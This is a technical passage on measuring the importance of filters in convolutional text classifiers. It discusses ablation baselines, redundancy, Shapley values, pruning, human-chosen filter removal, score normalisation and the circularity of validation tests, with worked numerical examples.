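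The baseline matters more when one keeps a few components and replaces all the others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that, when the selected components of its language models were replaced, results with zero, the average and resampling agreed to within seven points. When only those components were kept, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with the others set to zero and 3% with the others resampled. Zero did better partly because it also silenced components that opposed the prediction. In the invented network, zero does worse than the average. If only A is kept, accuracy is 50% with B and C at zero, because every margin is positive, and 100% with B and C at their averages. A claim that a few filters are enough for the task is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the baseline.

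Zero is less arbitrary for a text filter than for an attention head, because a pooled value of zero means that no n-gram activated the filter. Kim also trained his network with dropout, which randomly sets pooled values to zero during training and so accustoms the output layer to missing filters. Li and Janson agree that dropout makes zero ablation a more accurate measure of deletion, but they add that it also encourages redundancy among components, which makes each one look less important. It's easy to count how often a filter's pooled value is zero on the training texts. C's pooled value is never zero on these texts, so setting it to zero gives the output layer an input it has never encountered.

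Even a value that is common for one filter can be one that never occurs together with the other filters' values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that for most shapes of data, swapping single numbers between real inputs eventually produces combinations that no input produces. Whether this matters depends on the later layers. Suppose two filters always have the same pooled value, so a hidden unit that computes $\max(0,\ p_1 - p_2)$ is always off on real text. Setting $p_2$ to zero switches the unit on and changes the margin through a route that the network never uses. This can't happen if the pooled values feed directly into a linear output layer, because each filter's contribution is then independent of the others. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how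 common such dormant routes are.

### Filters that cover for each other

When A consists of two identical filters with a margin weight of 1.0 each, the network still labels every review correctly after either one is removed. Removing both lowers accuracy by 25 points, but testing filters one at a time misses this effect.

A drop in margin can show that a filter contributes even when removing it doesn't change accuracy. Removing either copy lowers the margin of the first positive review by 3.00, whether or not the other copy is still there. In a network with a linear output layer, it therefore makes sense to look for filters whose removal changes many margins without reducing accuracy, then remove them together. In a network the size of Kim's, with 300 filters, testing all 44,850 pairs is feasible, but testing all larger groups isn't. Filters that select the same n-gram in most texts are the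 natural groups to try first.

Another remedy is to remove one filter or group permanently and then test every other filter again. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) score each component by how much its effect grows after such a removal. In the invented network, removing one copy of A raises the other's effect from 0 to 25 points. They tested GPT-2-small on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. Removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the right name reduced its lead of 2.57 over the wrong name by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

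Gong and colleagues measured how well different scores picked out the eight backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own score reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score that used only the intact model. When they first removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, their result fell to about 0.40, so the backups are specific to the original three heads.

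Removing one attention head from a transformer can change what its backup heads do. Removing a convolutional filter can't change the other filters in its layer, because none of them receives its output. Another filter can compensate for the loss only in the sum that makes up the margin, or in later layers if there are any. Compensation is therefore a milder problem in Kim's network than in a language model.

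Shapley values can also be calculated for accuracy. The table gives them for the invented network, using a baseline of zero and averaged over all possible filter orders. With every filter set to zero, the network labels every text negative and is 50% accurate, so there are 50 percentage points to divide among the filters.

| Filter | Points lost if removed alone | Shapley value | Shapley value with A split in two |
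|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 16.7 | 6.25 for each copy |
| B | 50 | 29.2 | 35.4 |
| C | 0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Each copy of A now gets some credit, whereas removing one copy alone gave it none. C also gets a little credit, because its contribution keeps the first positive review above zero when A is missing and B is present. But splitting A reduces its total value from 16.7 to 12.5 and raises B's value, although B and all the network's predictions are unchanged. If the outcome were the margin, the values of the two copies would add up to A's old value. Shapley values for accuracy avoid the worst error of single removals, but they still depend on how many filters share a task.

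Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this method to Inception-v3, an image network with 17,216 filters. They fixed each removed filter at its average output, although they call this "zeroing out", and did not retrain the network. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it.

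Trying all orders is impossible at that size, so Ghorbani and Zou sample them and take two shortcuts. They stop following an order once the network is missing too many filters to work, and they spend further samples only on filters that might still belong among the top 100. Each shortcut reduces the computation roughly tenfold. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses both. For a few hundred text filters with stored pooled values, plain sampling is probably fast enough.

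### Pruning scores

Engineers ranked filters by importance before interpretability researchers did, because they wanted to shrink networks by pruning (removing) the least important filters. The pruning literature includes several measures of importance that take little compute. The simplest is the average size of the weights leading into or out of a filter.

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning*, instead defined a filter's importance as the accuracy the network loses without it, an idea they took from random forests, which combine many decision trees. They repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring filter and rescored the rest. In AlexNet, an image network, removing half of the 96 first-layer filters lowered accuracy only from 57% to 52%. They report that the 52% is 26% higher than the best result from scoring filters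 by their average weights. On LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the two scoring methods worked about equally well.

Scoring again after every removal matters when filters are redundant. Abbasi-Asl and Yu found that removing several low-scoring filters in one pass produced worse networks. The two copies of A show how this can happen. Both initially score zero, so a single pass would remove both and lose 25 points. A greedy procedure removes one, and the other then scores 25.

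One can also mask every filter whose average activation falls below a threshold, without testing the effect of each removal. In the invented network, this would remove A first, with an average pooled value of 1.5, and C last, although C is the only filter whose removal never lowers accuracy in the table of baselines. Low activity makes a filter a reasonable candidate for removal, but one still has to measure the accuracy without it.

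Pruning usually involves retraining, which tests whether the task requires a filter rather than whether the existing network relies on it. With some further training, Abbasi-Asl and Yu could reduce AlexNet's first layer to 58 filters at 54% accuracy, compared with 67 filters without it. The nine extra filters were useful to the network before retraining, but other weights could learn to replace them.

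### Letting people choose the filters

Accuracy on held-out text can't reveal that a filter relies on the wrong evidence if that evidence also predicts the right labels there. In their FIND framework, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore asked people which filters to remove. Their networks had 30 filters, ten each of widths two, three and four. For each filter, they drew a word cloud of the n-grams that max pooling had selected in the training texts, with larger type for higher activations. Ten crowd workers judged each cloud.

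To disable a filter, they set its output weights to zero, which has the same effect as setting its pooled value to zero. They then froze the filters and retrained the output layer on the original data. The remaining output weights and the constants could make up for part of the loss, so the results don't measure the effect of removal alone. But retraining has the advantage that it can correct the kind of offset that made B look so important.

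Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first tested whether people's judgements of filters predict how much performance drops when those filters are removed. The workers said which class each word cloud suggested, and a filter scored well if the answer matched its output weights. The researchers sorted the filters by score into three groups of ten and disabled one or two groups at a time. The networks had trained on only 500 Yelp reviews or 100 Amazon product reviews, so some filters were bound to be poor. The table gives the macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall and weights all classes equally, averaged over three networks.

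| Filters disabled | Yelp | Amazon Products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Top ten | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Bottom ten | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Top and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| Top and bottom | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| Middle and bottom | 0.705 | 0.754 |

Disabling the filters that people rated highest reduced performance the most. The small gain on Yelp from disabling the ten lowest-rated filters is weak evidence that those filters were harmful, because the standard deviation over the three networks was about 0.04.

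Disabling groups of filters in pairs shows redundancy in real text networks. On the Amazon data, disabling the top ten filters lowered performance by 0.085 and disabling the middle ten lowered it by 0.044, but disabling both groups together lowered it by 0.273. Disabling the bottom ten lowered performance by only 0.008 while the top ten were active, but by 0.075 once the top ten were gone, so filters that looked nearly useless were partly backups. Some of this effect would be expected in any network with only ten filters left, and disabling random groups of the same size would show how much.

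In the later experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used a majority vote instead of ranks. They disabled a filter if most workers didn't choose the class that its output weights favoured. On the biographies of surgeons and nurses, a dataset called Biosbias, networks tend to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. They measured this bias with two gaps:

$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{t}\,|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|, \qquad \text{FNED} = \sum_{t}\,|\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_t|$$

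FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates over all texts, and $t$ runs over two groups, the texts that mention men and the texts that mention women. If the overall false positive rate were 0.05, with 0.01 for men and 0.12 for women, the gap would be 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11.

The workers' votes disabled 11.33 filters on average. The false positive gap fell from 0.250 to 0.163 and the false negative gap from 0.338 to 0.149, while the macro F1 fell only from 0.950 to 0.934. One annotator then disabled all 12 filters whose main n-grams contained gendered words, even if the n-grams also named the occupation, and the gaps fell further to 0.118 and 0.085. The smaller gaps strongly suggest that the chosen filters carried gender information. But without a comparison that disables 11 or 12 random filters, it's hard to say how much of the improvement depended on which filters were disabled.

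On Waseem, a dataset for detecting abusive language, disabling the 12 filters selected by the workers' votes widened the false positive gap from 0.232 to 0.303. The false negative gap barely changed, from 0.212 to 0.220. Many filters responded to n-grams that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept these filters because they were relevant to abuse. With other filters disabled, the network may have relied on them more, especially after the output layer was retrained on the same biased data. The single annotator disabled 18 filters, including those the workers had kept for this reason, which reduced the false positive gap to 0.205 and the false negative gap to 0.184 but lowered macro F1 from 0.783 to 0.743.

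FIND also shows how a filter's worth can depend on the test set. In the network for Christian and atheist newsgroup posts, where many filters had learned people's names, the votes disabled 14.33 filters. This lowered macro F1 on further newsgroup posts from 0.853 to 0.828, but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on Religion, a set of web pages about the same two subjects. The names helped the network classify newsgroup posts but misled it on the web pages.

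Scores changed much less in a similar test with clothing reviews. Six filters were disabled based on the votes, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often occur in praise. The score on clothing reviews fell from 0.862 to 0.856, and the score on music reviews rose from 0.695 to 0.701.

### Scrambling filters

Marzban and Crick (2021), in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, damaged a whole layer of filters instead of removing single ones. Their network classifies film reviews as positive or negative and has two convolutional layers, the first with 32 filters of width five. Each filter has five blocks of 100 weights, one per word position. The researchers scrambled or replaced the first layer, froze it, and retrained all the later layers from random weights.

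| First layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned normally | 83.19% |
| Learned, then shuffled within each filter | 81.37% |
| Learned, then shuffled across all filters | 78.45% |
| Random | 67.93% |

Marzban and Crick count 160 shuffled units, so they apparently moved each block intact. Each block still responds to the same words, but at a different position or next to blocks from other filters. The network scores about 15 points higher with the learned layer than with a random one, and shuffling across filters removes about a third of that gain. They conclude that the values in the filters matter about twice as much as their order.

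That description fits the figures, but they measure what the rest of the network can achieve with a given first layer, since the later layers trained after each shuffle and could adapt to it. Shuffling the original network's first layer without retraining the later layers would probably have reduced accuracy far more. The loss of 1.82 points from shuffling within filters is also uncertain, because with about 5,000 test reviews each accuracy has a standard error of roughly half a point, and results also vary between training runs.

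In a second experiment, they used the first-layer filters to choose words. They scored each of the 23,363 words in the vocabulary by adding up its activations over all filters and positions, kept the top 5%, and trained a new network on reviews that contained only those 1,169 words. It reached 82.53%, compared with 83.19% for the full vocabulary. They then repeated the comparison with word vectors that could change during training:

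| Vocabulary | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All words | 85.33% |
| Top 5% by filter score | 84.42% |
| All except the top 5% | 74.52% |
| Random 5% | 64.29% |

The top words are clearly informative, since removing them lowers performance by almost 11 points even though 95% of the vocabulary remains. The comparison with random words is not entirely fair, because most words in a large vocabulary are rare, so keeping only a random 5% leaves many reviews nearly empty. Random words with the same frequencies as the top words would be a better control.

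The word score also reveals little about individual filters. It is a sum without output weights, so a word's score is the dot product of its vector and the sum of all 160 blocks. If one filter gives "dreadful" +5 and another gives it −5, the two cancel, even though the word strongly affects both filters.

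## Making scores comparable across texts, phrases and filters

Marzban and Crick's word score adds up activations from 32 filters as if they were in the same units, which they usually aren't. The same number can mean different things in a short text and a long one, for a common word and a rare phrase, or for two filters whose weights differ in size. Each problem can be corrected, but the correction discards information that may be needed to answer another question.

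### Text length

With mean pooling, the same match adds less to a filter's pooled value when the text is longer. Suppose one n-gram gives a filter an activation of 4 and every other n-gram gives it 0. The mean is 0.8 in a text with 5 positions and 0.2 in a text with 20.

Padding can reverse this effect. Many networks take inputs of a fixed size, so researchers pad short texts with a blank symbol. Zhao and colleagues, whose network uses max pooling, padded every review to 1,000 words. If a network instead averaged over all 1,000 positions, and the blanks had activations of zero, a match with an activation of 4 would add 0.004 to the mean in any review. Longer reviews would then tend to score higher, because they have room for more matches. Na and colleagues report that a filter's mean activation increases with input length. That would be odd if the average covered only the text's own positions,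 so padding is one possible explanation.

Under max pooling, a longer text gives the filter more chances to find a match. Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, work out the simplest case. If each position passes a threshold with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $P$ positions passes is

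$$1-(1-\alpha)^P$$

With $\alpha$ at 1%, a text with 20 positions passes 18% of the time and one with 200 positions passes 87% of the time. The expected share of positions that pass is 1% at both lengths, but the share varies more in the short text, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points compared with 0.7 in the long one.

Text length also affects how well a filter separates two classes. The table shows how often a hypothetical filter passes at least once in a text if 1% of positions pass in praise and 0.5% pass in complaints.

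| Positions | Praise | Complaints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2% | 9.5% | 8.7 points |
| 140 | 75.5% | 50.4% | 25.1 points |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |

In very long reviews the filter nearly always passes its threshold, so passing gives almost no information about the label. Fixing this requires the activations at every position; dividing the pooled value by the text's length won't work.

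Boureau and colleagues describe two ways to make scores comparable across texts of different lengths. The first is to draw many samples of $P$ positions from a text, take the maximum of each and average these maxima. With samples of 20, the 200-position text has the same expected pass rate as the 20-position text, 18%. The second is to put the share of positions that pass into the formula above and use one fixed $P$ for all texts. This is faster but crude for short texts. With $P = 50$, a single match in 20 positions gives 0.92, while no match gives 0.

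In their experiments on images, the formula with the best $P$ always beat both mean and max pooling. On one set of scenes, it reached an average recognition rate of 72.6%, compared with 69.8% for mean pooling and 64.8% for max pooling. They trained a classifier on the corrected values, though, so these results aren't direct evidence that the correction describes an existing filter better.

The 87% is probably too high, because it was calculated as if positions were independent. Neighbouring n-grams share words, so matches tend to cluster. Sampling runs of neighbouring positions, rather than scattered ones, would keep the clusters intact.

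We shouldn't correct for length when measuring how far a filter moved a prediction. The output layer receives the uncorrected pooled value, so if long reviews activate a filter more, the filter changes their margins more.

Replicated text gives every candidate phrase the same number of positions, but it contains more copies of short phrases. "Rude" and a space take up 5 characters, while "absolute worst place" and a space take up 21, so a text of 210 characters holds 42 copies of the first and 10 of the second. If each copy gives an activation of 4 at one position and 0 elsewhere, the mean activations are 0.80 and 0.19. Replication therefore favours short phrases for a filter like this one, whereas scoring single copies favours long ones. The bias is smaller if the filter responds at several positions within the long phrase. Replication also does not make a phrase's score comparable with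 that of a real sentence.

### Phrase length and rarity

Before settling on replicated text, Na and colleagues tried three measures that use real sentences. Each measure favoured long phrases for a different reason, so the researchers rejected all three.

The first was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Here the two things are a phrase $c$ and a place among the $K$ sentences that most activate filter $j$:

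$$\text{PMI}_j(c) = \ln\frac{p(j,c)}{p(j)\,p(c)} = \ln\frac{m_c\,N}{K\,n_c}$$

$N$ is the number of sentences, $n_c$ is how many of them contain the phrase, and $m_c$ is how many of the top $K$ sentences contain it. Na and colleagues divide $m_c$ by $K$ instead of $N$ to get $p(j,c)$, which adds the same constant to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The table uses $N = 100{,}000$ and $K = 10$.

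| Candidate | Sentences with it | Top 10 sentences with it | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase that occurs once | 1 | 1 | ln 10,000 = 9.2 |
| Phrase found only in the top 10 | 10 | 10 | ln 10,000 = 9.2 |
| Common word | 1,000 | 10 | ln 100 = 4.6 |

The phrase that occurs once scores far higher than the common word and the same as a phrase that fits the filter perfectly. But there is hardly any evidence that the filter responds to this rare phrase. All candidates come from the top 10 sentences, so any phrase that occurs once in the corpus scores 9.2 automatically. The evidence for the common word is much stronger, because the word is in 1% of all sentences and the chance that ten random sentences would all contain it is about 1 in $10^{20}$.

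Long phrases are usually rare, so they score highest. Na and colleagues recognized this as a problem because long phrases scored highest even in early layers, where a filter covers too few characters to detect them. One remedy is to require a phrase to appear in, say, three of the top 10 sentences, but this would also exclude rare phrases that do activate the filter.

The second measure, occlusion, replaces the phrase with meaningless characters in each top sentence that contains it, and records how far the filter's mean activation $\bar a_j$ falls:

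$$\text{Occlusion}_j(c) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{s \in \text{top } K,\ c \in s}\big[\bar a_j(s) - \bar a_j(s \text{ without } c)\big]$$

$Z$ is a normalising constant. The main problem here is phrase length, rather than rarity. Hiding "hit the ball" usually removes everything that hiding "hit" would, and more, so longer phrases tend to get higher scores. For example, with the Elec filter's word scores and blanks scored as zero, hiding "pleased" in "'m really pleased" lowers the n-gram's activation by 5.05, hiding "really pleased" lowers it by 6.91, and hiding all three words lowers it by 9.50.

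Dividing by the number of words reverses the order, giving 5.05, 3.46 and 3.17, but then no phrase can score higher than its best word. A fairer comparison might be to hide random stretches of the same length in the same sentence and measure how much more the phrase matters. That takes more runs of the network, but it keeps occlusion's advantage of testing the phrase in its natural context.

The third measure was inclusion selectivity:

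$$\text{Sel}_j(c) = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max_s \bar a_j(s) - \min_s \bar a_j(s)}$$

Here $\mu_+$ is the filter's mean activation on training sentences that contain the phrase, $\mu_-$ is its mean on those that don't, and the denominator is the range of its activations over all training sentences. Suppose the range is 0 to 10 and $\mu_-$ is 1. A phrase that occurs only in the sentence with the highest activation has a $\mu_+$ of 10 and a selectivity of 0.9. A word that occurs in 1,000 sentences with an average activation of 5 has a selectivity of 0.4. Every other phrase found only in the top sentence also gets 0.9, even if it has no effect on the filter's activation. Na and colleagues note that a very large corpus would reduce the problem, since each phrase would occur often enough for a good estimate, but they consider this impractical.

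Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found a similar weakness in the plain difference between the two means, which favours descriptions that are too specific. The Pearson correlation between a filter's activations and the presence of the phrase did better. For a phrase that is either present or absent, it equals

$$r = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the filter's activations and $q$ is the share of sentences with the phrase. If $\sigma$ is 2 in the example and there are 100,000 sentences, the phrase that occurs once gets 0.01 and the common word gets 0.20. The square root now holds rare phrases back. That's helpful when a phrase has only one occurrence, but it can also hide a genuine second pattern that activates the filter strongly in a few dozen sentences.

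With any of these measures, a simple precaution is to take the candidates from one half of the corpus and score them on the other. This removes any phrase that occurs only once. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise recommend using separate texts to find and evaluate a description.

### Filters on different scales

If we multiply a filter's weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, its activations become ten times as large but every prediction stays the same, because max pooling and the ReLU both preserve multiplication by a positive number. We therefore can't use the size of an activation to judge whether one filter is more important than another. The filter's contribution to the margin doesn't change under this rescaling, because the change in the output weight cancels the change in the activation.

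*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) makes the same point about units with different activation ranges. If one unit's activations run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 10, both maxima may be equally important to the next layer. The paper's method divides each unit's activations by their largest absolute value. It keeps zero fixed because positive and negative activations can stand for different features. Baeumel and colleagues used a similar scale when they chose the neurons that a word activated most relative to each neuron's maximum.

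The table applies several kinds of scaling to the first positive review in the invented three-filter network. The means, ranges and standard deviations come from all four reviews in that example.

| Scaling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pooled value | 3.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Divided by the maximum | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Centred (minus the mean) | +1.50 | −1.25 | +0.50 |
| Centred, divided by the range | +0.60 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
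| Standardised (centred, divided by the standard deviation) | +1.41 | −1.21 | +1.00 |

Centring removes C's high average, so C no longer looks like the most active filter, but it leaves the activations in each filter's own units. Dividing by the range or the standard deviation puts the filters on a common scale but also makes C's small variation look large. C changes this margin by only 0.1 relative to its average baseline, yet its standardised value is +1.00. Standardising a filter that hardly varies mostly magnifies noise, so it makes sense to drop such filters first, as Ayers and colleagues did.

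A pooled value of zero means that no n-gram activated the filter, but after centring, zero means only that the filter responded as much as usual. The uncentred value is therefore better for finding texts that lack the filter's pattern.

The range also depends on just two texts, which makes it sensitive to outliers. Suppose a filter's activations on 10,000 texts run from 0 to 10, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a concept raises the activation by 2. The selectivity is 0.20. If one text, perhaps a review that repeats the same word fifty times, gets an activation of 40, the selectivity drops to 0.05. The standard deviation rises only to 1.55, so the same difference divided by the standard deviation falls from 1.33 to 1.29. A range from the 1st to the 99th percentile would also be stable.

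Adding texts can widen a range but never narrow it, so the same filter will tend to have lower selectivity on a larger corpus. This makes it risky to compare selectivities between datasets of very different sizes.

Replicated text can push selectivity above 1, because it affects $\mu_+$ but not the range, which comes from the training texts. If training activations run from 0 to 5 and $\mu_-$ is 1, no set of training sentences can have a selectivity above 0.8, but a replicated text with a mean activation of 8 has a selectivity of 1.4. This could well happen in practice, since most of the filters Na and colleagues studied responded more strongly to some replicated text than to any training sentence. The two scores therefore can't be compared as if they were on a scale with a fixed maximum.

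*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) presents a related score, MeanSelect, which takes the maximum and minimum from the concept's words instead of the whole corpus. Dividing by that range gives a higher score to units that respond to the concept consistently. The score can't be computed for a concept that occurs only once, because the range is then zero.

Centring the activations also affects how well a measure matches filters to concepts. If the concept is "positive review", the four reviews have the labels 1, 1, 0 and 0. The cosine similarity between these labels and C's pooled values is 0.70, even though C responds equally to praise and complaints. C's Pearson correlation with the labels is 0, because Pearson correlation subtracts the means first. For A, which separates the reviews, the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the correlation is 0.94.

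Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose correct concepts were known, scored every pairing of unit and concept, and checked whether the correct pairings came first. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.877, cosine similarity 0.867 and the plain difference between means 0.695. Despite cosine similarity's high score, they have reservations about it because it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. The difference between means may have scored low partly because it is larger for units with large activations.

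Using only the order of the texts also avoids the problem of scale. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), which concerns language models, measures a unit's selectivity by its average precision. The method ranks the texts from highest to lowest activation. For each text with the concept, it calculates the share of texts up to and including that one that have the concept, then averages these shares. If the two positive reviews ranked first and fourth out of four, the average precision would be (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Multiplying all the activations by 10, adding 5 to each or greatly increasing the highest one doesn't change the score, because the order stays the same.

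Average precision ignores the size of the differences between activations, so a filter whose activations differ by only 0.001 between praise and complaints can get a perfect score. Scores also depend on how common the concept is. A filter unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5 if half the texts have it and about 0.01 if 1% do, so an average precision of 0.3 is impressive for a rare concept but poor for a common one.

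*ConceptTracer* (2026) instead defines selectivity as one concept's share of a unit's total score over a list of concepts. If the list contains only praise and food, a filter that scores 0.4 for praise and 0.1 for food has a selectivity of 0.8 for praise. Adding three more concepts that each score 0.1 lowers this to 0.5, although the filter hasn't changed. Selectivity can therefore be compared between filters only if the list of concepts is the same.

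### Combining scores from many texts

To rank filters over a whole corpus, we have to combine their scores from individual texts. Averaging the signed scores doesn't work for Shapley values with an average baseline when the output layer is linear, because every filter would get a score of zero. Each Shapley value is proportional to the difference between the filter's activation on that text and its mean activation, and these differences add up to zero over the texts that define the mean.

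Taking the absolute values first avoids the cancellation. In the invented network, the averages become 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.1 for C. But they no longer show the direction of the effect, or whether it follows the label. Signed averages within each class show both:

| Filter | Mean over positive reviews | Mean over negative reviews | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
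| B | +1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Phrase scores are harder to combine across texts than filter scores because each phrase occurs in only some of the texts. Zhao and colleagues object to adding up absolute Shapley values because a phrase with one extreme score can outrank phrases that matter regularly. For example, "No problems" scored 1.192 in a single review, more than the total for a phrase that scores 0.10 in each of ten reviews. Summing can also favor common phrases that matter little in any one review, since a phrase that scores only 0.01 in each of 1,000 reviews would total 10.

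They use ranks instead. In each review, after summing duplicates, they rank the n-grams and keep the top $k$. If a phrase makes the top $k$ in $m$ reviews, with ranks $r_1$ to $r_m$, its global score is

$$G = \frac{s(r_1) + \dots + s(r_m)}{m + k}$$

There are two versions of $s$. The inverse rank average uses $s(r) = 1/r$, and the uniform rank average uses $s(r) = (k+1-r)/k$. For a phrase with ranks 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 and $k = 5$, they give

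$$\frac{1+1+1+0.5+0.5}{5+5} = 0.40 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1+1+1+0.8+0.8}{5+5} = 0.46$$

The inverse version penalises second place more heavily. In both versions, the $k$ in the denominator works like $k$ extra reviews in which the phrase scored nothing. A phrase that came first in its only review therefore gets 1/6, or 0.17, instead of 1. Adding a few imaginary sentences with an activation of $\mu_-$ to each phrase's average would help with inclusion selectivity in the same way.

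On the Amazon reviews, the phrases with the highest uniform rank averages were "easy" (0.836) and "very pleased with" (0.740) for praise, and "poor" (0.757) and "waste" (0.754) for complaints. One extreme review could not have produced the score for "easy". Each rank counts for at most 1, so a score of 0.836 requires at least 5.1 times as many top-$k$ appearances as $k$, or 26 reviews if $k$ is 5.

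However, ranks discard the size of each score, so a review's top phrase counts the same whether it scores 3.7 or 0.05. Ranking also makes the results depend on text length again. If the filters select only four different n-grams in a short review, all four make the top five.

A more serious problem is that $m$ leaves out the reviews in which the phrase appeared but didn't make the top $k$. With $k = 5$, a phrase that came first in 50 reviews gets 50/55, or 0.91, even if it also appeared in 5,000 others without any effect. Dividing by the number of reviews that contain the phrase, plus $k$, would lower its score to 0.01. This seems better for finding phrases that matter reliably, while the original formula suits finding phrases that are sometimes decisive.

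Rank averages would also work for filters, but the scores of near-identical filters should be added together first. Otherwise each copy takes a place in the ranking and pushes other filters down.

### Which normalisation for which question

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Which n-grams activate this filter most? | Raw activation, since all the values are on the filter's own scale |
| Is this filter's pattern equally common in short and long texts? | Share of positions above a threshold |
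| Which phrase in real text best describes this filter? | Pearson correlation, measured on sentences that didn't supply the candidates |
| Which filters respond unusually strongly to this text? | Standardised pooled value, without filters that hardly vary |
| Which filters best separate texts with a concept from texts without it? | Pearson correlation, or average precision if only the order matters |
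| Which filters moved this prediction? | Contribution to the margin, without any further scaling |
| Which filters move predictions towards each class? | Mean contribution to the margin within each class |
| Which phrases matter across a corpus? | Rank average that counts every text with the phrase |

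## Testing whether a measure is valid

Na and colleagues checked their descriptions of filters with the selectivity score from the previous section, which is $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ divided by the range of the filter's activations. This time they scored all three phrases in a filter's description together. $\mu_-$ is then the average activation over training sentences that contain none of the three phrases, and $\mu_+$ is the average over one of four sets of texts:

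| Set | Texts |
|---|---|
| Replicated | Each phrase, repeated up to the average length of a training sentence |
| One instance | Each phrase once, on its own |
| Inclusion | Training sentences with at least one of the phrases |
| Random | Training sentences drawn at random |

The replicated set had the highest mean selectivity in every dataset, by a clear margin. The one-instance and inclusion sets came next, and the random set came last, with values near zero. The overall pattern was the same with one, five or ten phrases per filter. Na and colleagues concluded that filters respond selectively to particular phrases and that their method finds those phrases.

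### What selection does to the score

The test is partly circular because Na and colleagues chose the three phrases whose replicated texts produced the filter's highest mean activations, then measured the filter's mean activation on the same texts. For this set, $\mu_+$ is therefore the average of the three highest degrees of alignment.

Every filter has some phrases that activate it more than others. Suppose a filter's mean activation on replicated text is normally distributed across phrases, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and that $\mu_-$ is also 1 and the range is 5. Three phrases picked at random have an expected selectivity of 0. The top three of 100 candidates average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a selectivity of about 0.44.

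The phrases are correct in that the filter does have high activations on them, but a filter with no preference for any recognisable kind of phrase could get the same score. Comparing with the random set can't detect this, because a random sample of sentences has about the same mean activation as the whole corpus, regardless of the filter or the phrases.

New text doesn't help with the replicated set either, because "the ball the ball the ball" gives the same activation whichever corpus the phrase came from. A better comparison uses random phrases selected the same way. For each filter, researchers can draw as many phrases from the whole corpus as the filter had candidates, match them for length and frequency, and keep the three with the highest activations on replicated text. If these three are as selective as the original three, the filter's top sentences added no information.

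Held-out text does help with the inclusion set, which contains the sentences the phrases were taken from. Suppose a phrase occurs in 20 training sentences. Three are among the filter's top ten, with an activation of 9, and the other 17 average 2, so $\mu_+$ is 3.05. If other words caused the three high activations, new sentences with the phrase should average about 2. With a $\mu_-$ of 1 and a range of 10, the selectivity then falls from 0.205 to 0.10.

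Na and colleagues also offer less circular evidence. They looked up the phrases in three sets of pretrained word vectors and found that phrases of the same filter were closer in meaning in deeper layers. These distances are calculated without the filter's activations. However, a filter's phrases all come from the same ten sentences, and any three phrases from ten sentences about football will be related. Their similarity would then still be evidence about the filter, but not about the method for choosing phrases.

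### How many filters respond to a phrase

The selection of phrases also affects the two correlations from the first section. The number of filters with a phrase in their description correlates with the phrase's frequency (0.732) and with its effect on the loss (0.492). Na and colleagues take these correlations as evidence that the network learns to identify phrases that are common or important for the task.

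The procedure itself could produce part of the first correlation. A phrase can enter a filter's description only if it occurs in the filter's top ten sentences. Even if those sentences were chosen at random, a phrase found in 1% of the corpus's sentences would have a 9.6% chance of becoming a candidate, compared with 0.1% for a phrase found in 0.01% of them.

The correlation with the loss has a related problem. Hiding a phrase changes the loss only in sentences that contain it, so its effect on the average loss is a product:

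$$\Delta_c = q_c\, d_c$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of sentences with phrase $c$, and $d_c$ is the average change in loss in those sentences. Of two phrases that matter equally where they occur, the one that is ten times as common has ten times the effect. If frequency and effect correlate at $\rho$ across phrases, then the correlation between filter count and effect, with frequency held constant, is

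$$\frac{0.492 - 0.732\rho}{\sqrt{(1-0.732^2)(1-\rho^2)}}$$

This is 0.42 if $\rho$ is 0.3 and zero if $\rho$ is 0.67. Na and colleagues don't report $\rho$, so it's unclear whether useful phrases get more filters than equally common useless ones.

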